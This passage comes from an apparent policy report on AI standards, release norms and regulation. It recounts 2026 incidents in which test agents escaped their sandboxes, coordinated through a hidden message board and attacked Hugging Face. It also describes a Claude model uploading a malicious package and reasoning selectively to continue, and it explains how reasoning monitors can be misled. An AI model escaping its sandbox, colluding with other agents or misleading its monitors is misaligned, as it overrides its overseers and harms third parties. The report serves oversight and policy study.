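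A perfect fix for prompt injection in current models is unlikely. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible if a model represents instructions and data in the same way and nothing else enforces the separation. The proof does not establish how often attacks must succeed, and it does not rule out perfect prevention with a different architecture.

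### How often people change providers

Fradkin recorded the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter between 11 January and 11 April 2025, and examined the release of three new models. Developers adopted each new model quickly, and demand settled within a few weeks. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but use of competitors' models did not obviously change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, no rival model clearly lost users.

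He also examined four popular applications, two for programming and two for chatting with characters. All four used a mix of models from different companies.

Demand did not simply follow price and test scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 per cent on a programming test without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 per cent, but people used Claude more. Fradkin could not tell whether users preferred some quality that the test missed or chose Claude because of habit, brand or how it worked with their coding tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also new, and its free version had usage limits.

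These are good records of what people did, but they come from a marketplace that exists to make switching easy. They exclude ChatGPT's own users and many large applications, so they probably overstate how easily the average customer switches.

Firms seem to change providers less often. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that 11 per cent of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66 per cent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. It also reports that OpenAI's share of firms' spending on language models fell from 50 to 27 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 per cent. These figures come from market research, so they deserve less weight than Fradkin's records.

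The two findings are compatible, because firms can add a provider without dropping the old one. Average spending per firm rose from about $4.5 million to $7 million in two years, so much of the shift could have come from new spending. In that case, an existing program would be fairly hard to replace, but the market would still be open to newcomers.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o

Some users are attached to a particular model's character. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says some people had grown attached to the model, which had a reputation for trying to please users.

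OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work and liked GPT-4o's conversational warmth. It used their feedback to adjust the personality of later models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It removed the model on that date, though programs could still call it.

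OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The estimate of 800,000 people is rough because it applies that percentage to ChatGPT's total number of users. The percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of subscribers.

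Three days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to recreate the model for themselves rather than accept the substitute.

The protests delayed the withdrawal by about six months but did not prevent it. OpenAI controlled the model and could wait until most people had moved to a newer one. A company that wants to withdraw a model for safety reasons may not have six months, so it would help to keep a tested replacement ready and tell users in advance that any model may be withdrawn. OpenAI seems to have made withdrawals more routine since then. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the models meant to make up for the loss of GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026.

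### Whether models can translate between standards

If language models can translate between interfaces, standards may matter much less than they did for railways. A model can read the documentation for two message formats and write a program to convert between them. AI-written code has already made it easier to move between chips in a similar way. A model may also be able to use a tool through its ordinary commands, without MCP. On this view, a poor standard would be a small nuisance because people could replace it whenever they liked.

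This argument is strong for message formats. Open Responses observes that the main providers already use similar building blocks, such as messages and requests to call tools, and differ mostly in how they format them. OpenRouter was converting between hundreds of models before the standard was written.

However, translation does not reproduce a model's behaviour. A firm that has tuned its instructions for one model has to test them again on another, and this testing probably accounts for more of the switching cost than the format does. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists risks even in moving the same model from one hosting company to another, including badly formed output, shortened inputs and drifting quality.

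A new protocol also needs the consent of the people who run the tools. A bank may refuse connections that use an unfamiliar protocol, even if a model could easily translate the messages. Using a model to translate each message as it arrives would also expose one more model to prompt injection. It would be safer to have a model write a conversion program once and have people check it.

### Which layers can still change

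Individual chat models are weakly entrenched. When OpenAI removed one that people loved, the main obstacle was their protest. The general format of a conversation with a helpful character is probably more entrenched, because hundreds of millions of people have learned to use it, but there is little evidence on how they would respond to something else. Each company can try other formats without asking its competitors, so outside action to keep the format open to change is not urgent.

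Message formats are also weakly entrenched. Many developers already use several providers, and converting between formats is easy. Firms stay with one provider mostly because testing a new model takes work, which a better standard would only slightly reduce.

MCP is moderately entrenched and becoming more so. Its maintainers were still able to replace its core in July 2026, about twenty months after its release. Ten servers account for most of the measured installations, so an agreement among a few operators could still cover much of its use. That will get harder as firms build more private servers and stop maintaining old ones. If MCP needs a way to label who wrote each piece of text in a tool's result, its maintainers should add one soon.

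Putting instructions and data in the same stream is the most entrenched choice, since nearly every assistant and agent depends on it. The warning came in time, but no complete alternative was available, so the design's survival is only weak evidence for the power problem. Companies could, and still can, choose how much authority to give agents that read untrusted text. David C notes that attacks on databases peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, and that better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Limiting agents' permissions now would make them somewhat less useful, but it would be much less disruptive than rebuilding the businesses that will otherwise come to depend on those permissions.

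## Release and testing norms for frontier AI

Frontier AI companies follow customary practices, or deployment norms, when they test, release, monitor and withdraw models. A company can abandon most of these norms overnight because no equipment or trained users depend on them. Publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) is an exception, because nobody can recall the copies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, which put more pressure on the industry's testing norms than any earlier event.

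### Staged release and public launch

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This was close to Collingridge's advice, since OpenAI could watch for harm and stop at any stage. But it could not stop others from releasing similar models, and in August two researchers at Brown University published one the same size as the full GPT-2.

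Withholding research can also backfire. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission at the start of the Second World War. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed the gap and took it as confirmation that fission had military uses. A company that withholds a model similarly shows its competitors what is achievable.

The release of ChatGPT set the opposite norm. OpenAI opened it to the public in November 2022 and fixed problems as users found them, and Google and Microsoft announced chatbots about ten weeks later. Any company can still hold a model back without permission, but it risks losing customers to companies that release theirs.

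In 2026 companies partly reversed this norm for models that are good at hacking. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model, and it then delayed parts of Astra's development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that further tests confirmed Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 1 September OpenAI cleared Astra for release but at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic gives selected partners Claude Mythos 5, which runs without safeguards against hacking, while ordinary customers get models with those safeguards.

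### Open weights

In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and somebody leaked them within about a week. Meta and many Chinese developers have since published weights on purpose. Open weights let customers retrain a model to resist prompt injection, which people who rent a closed model cannot do. Open weights also let anyone run the model without the developer's monitoring or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

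A company can change its policy on open weights at any time. OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its main language models after GPT-2, then released an open model called gpt-oss in August 2025. But nobody can undo a release, so the intervention window closes separately for each model when its weights are uploaded. A government restriction on open weights next year would affect only models released after it took effect.

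### Safety reports and frameworks

Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card, with each major model, but they have sometimes published it late or not at all. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its report, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one.

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks in late 2023. A framework lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required once a model reaches them. The company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and can rewrite the document. In 2025 OpenAI changed its framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. *Time* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to hold back until it had adequate safeguards, even if other companies did not.

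The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) describes how this kind of restraint can fail. Scientists broadly agreed that nobody should yet edit the genes of human embryos, but no binding rule stopped a Chinese scientist from announcing the first gene-edited babies in 2018. China criminalized the practice only afterwards.

Frameworks have had some effect, though. OpenAI's framework required the company to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously slowed one of its own models because of hacking risks. But OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and report serious safety incidents, though they can still rewrite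 their frameworks.

### How OpenAI's agents broke out

ExploitGym tests whether an AI agent can break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret text called a flag. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with weaker safeguards than its public products. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another, but they could install software packages from an internal store called Artifactory.

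OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet through Artifactory. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents overloaded Artifactory and the security team rebuilt it, but the people leading the rebuild didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

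Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

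Many of these agents had impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

The agents could already work out the flags by reverse engineering. But they believed the scoring program would also check that they had used the intended flaw, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

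OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company later admitted that earlier signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Employees had seen the warning signs in time, so telling the right people would have helped more than better forecasting.

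### Anthropic changes its explanation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems. It found a fourth in August while collecting records for METR, then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, the instructions said Claude had no internet access, but an outside testing company had left the connection open by mistake.

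In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python users install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned selectively to justify continuing and had been reckless. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not predicted misbehaviour this serious.

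Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because their assessments would have relied on the model's mistaken conclusion that nothing was real. Readable reasoning is therefore useful but should be paired with a separate check on what the model does.

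### Responses to the incidents

| Date in 2026 | Response | What changed in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet | It restarted each type of work only after a security check |
| August | Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own | It added monitors that block escape attempts |
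| 18 August | OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | It now monitors all such training and testing that involves tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or better |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted its largest training run | The run has stricter isolation and monitoring |
| 31 August | Anthropic announced that outside tests had resumed | Testers must isolate the model, check that each task can be solved, state what is off limits and monitor the test live |
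| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | Nothing yet; the state wants court orders |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing yet |

The companies changed their testing within weeks, so the failure did create another opportunity to act. The new controls are also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

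It is harder to say how much of this the failure caused. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI saying that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone, and Astra's abilities gave the company a separate reason to act. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a freeze of about a month on changes to its training tasks in April, well before the incidents became public. During it, staff found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. But this work largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and Anthropic corrected that only after July.

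The deaths at the Bayway lead plant in 1924 stopped sales of leaded petrol for much longer than two weeks, but the government never carried out the monitoring its experts had asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic have at least started monitoring, but no outside body makes them continue, and they will be tempted to cut the 20 per cent overhead once public attention moves on. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings.

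California's lawsuit could make some of these changes compulsory. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents in more than 80 tests but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). It also accuses the company of obstructing its inquiry (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A company spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer has found (Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

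The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. The court could find far more violations, for example by counting each misleading statement as one, but an order to change testing practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

### Capabilities are getting harder to measure

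Rules that depend on a model's abilities need a way to measure those abilities. METR uses a time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models managed about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

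The trend is better established than any single estimate. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks at the time to be more precise. At the current pace, that interval covers about 13 months of progress.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in those times could still make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI models have almost as little trouble with a 30-minute task as with a 2-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes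 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Tasks that a computer can check may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with companies' own data on tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress. Two experts who agree on how fast AI is improving could therefore disagree by a year and a half about when it will reach a level that matters for safety.

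Safety tests have similar problems. Astra scored 100 per cent on one hacking benchmark, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen test material in training, so it built another benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and planted forbidden targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models still took harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, but only after writing that the situation was simulated.

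Outsiders also depend on what companies let them publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ethyl once had similar control over the Bureau of Mines' papers on leaded petrol. METR could at least disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence.

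### Slowing down together

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested on 28 July that the company might need to pace its development, Forkast reports. A month later Anthropic called for a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down, and some of its leaders signed a letter asking for more coordination.

The pace of progress explains why companies want their competitors to pause when they do. If one developer stops completely while its competitors continue on METR's trend, after two weeks their models' time horizons will be about 9 per cent longer than its own, a gap it can probably tolerate. After six months they will be about three times as long.

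However, competitors that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published experts' answers on the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to give guidance.

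The experts' position seems right for testing. Companies can share incident reports or agree on how to isolate a sandbox without limiting what they sell, and guidance could confirm that this is legal. A joint pause in training is much closer to the output limits that antitrust law exists to prevent. The southern railways changed gauge through a cartel that also fixed prices, and a broad antitrust exemption could let AI companies fix prices too. If a long pause becomes necessary, a government should order it, because a government can also bind companies that refuse to join.

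### The law in late 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Those powers may not cover the tests that went wrong. By October the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test models, but some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, and Anthropic's incidents happened in pre-release tests. If the lawyers are right, Europe has regulated the sale of models but not the testing during which these agents escaped.

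The US government has no comparable powers and doesn't seem to want them. According to Bloomberg, President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". The White House learned of the Astra delay because OpenAI chose to tell it.

Rivalry between governments makes agreement harder. Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, argues that states use national security to justify rules that mainly serve their own advantage. On this view, export controls and competing legal standards also worsen the information problem by making it harder for countries to learn from one another's rules.

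### Act now or wait

People who think the window is closing can point to AI's growing role in AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) later all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI systems would probably outperform the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. By then, most of the relevant testing could happen inside companies, faster than outsiders could follow. OpenAI also expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. No company will then be able to pause those models or monitor every copy.

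The forecast is uncertain because it relies on an estimate whose main evidence is secret and on a trend that may not carry over to real research. The argument about open models requires far fewer assumptions. If open models are six months behind closed ones, restricting a closed model gives about six months before an open model matches it.

The opposing case is that people still understand these systems too poorly to write good rules. A regulator who acted on Anthropic's explanation in July would have required a network cable to be disconnected but done nothing about the model's recklessness. A regulator who relied on monitors that read a model's reasoning would have chosen a method that Mythos 5 could mislead. A legal threshold based on this year's hacking benchmark would already be useless, since Astra gets every question right. Rules also tend to stay in force after the reasons for them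 are gone, as critics of early control warn.

This objection is strong against writing technical methods and test scores into law, but much weaker against a duty to record incidents, report them promptly and admit independent investigators. That duty would have helped whether the cause was a bad connection or a reckless model, and it would produce the knowledge needed to write better rules. An expiry date, which the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA lacked, would limit the damage if the duty proved useless.

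### A verdict on each norm

Staged or restricted release is easy to start and to abandon. It worked tolerably for GPT-2 and is now working for models with hacking abilities, but its main benefit is a delay of months. Companies should use that time to help others fix the security flaws their models can find.

The practice of launching models to the public quickly is moderately entrenched, because companies that wait lose ground to competitors. The delay to Astra suggests that a company can still hold back a launch for a few weeks when the danger is specific. The case for a general rule against quick launches is weak.

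Deciding late does the most harm with open weights, because releases are permanent even though each company's policy is still easy to change. Developers should therefore have to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing its weights, and to repeat the tests after someone has tried to train away its refusals. The evidence so far does not justify banning open weights altogether.

The practice of publishing safety reports is weakly established. A legal duty to publish them carries little risk of locking in a mistake, because legislators can easily revise a disclosure rule. The reports also give outsiders some of the knowledge they lack.

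Companies can weaken their own frameworks too easily. The law should hold them to the frameworks they publish and require public notice before they relax them. The thresholds should remain open to revision as the tests change.

Testing practices changed more than the other norms did in the summer of 2026, and they could change back just as fast. Governments should require incident reports and independent investigations in the coming months, while the companies still have their new controls running and would have to change little to comply.
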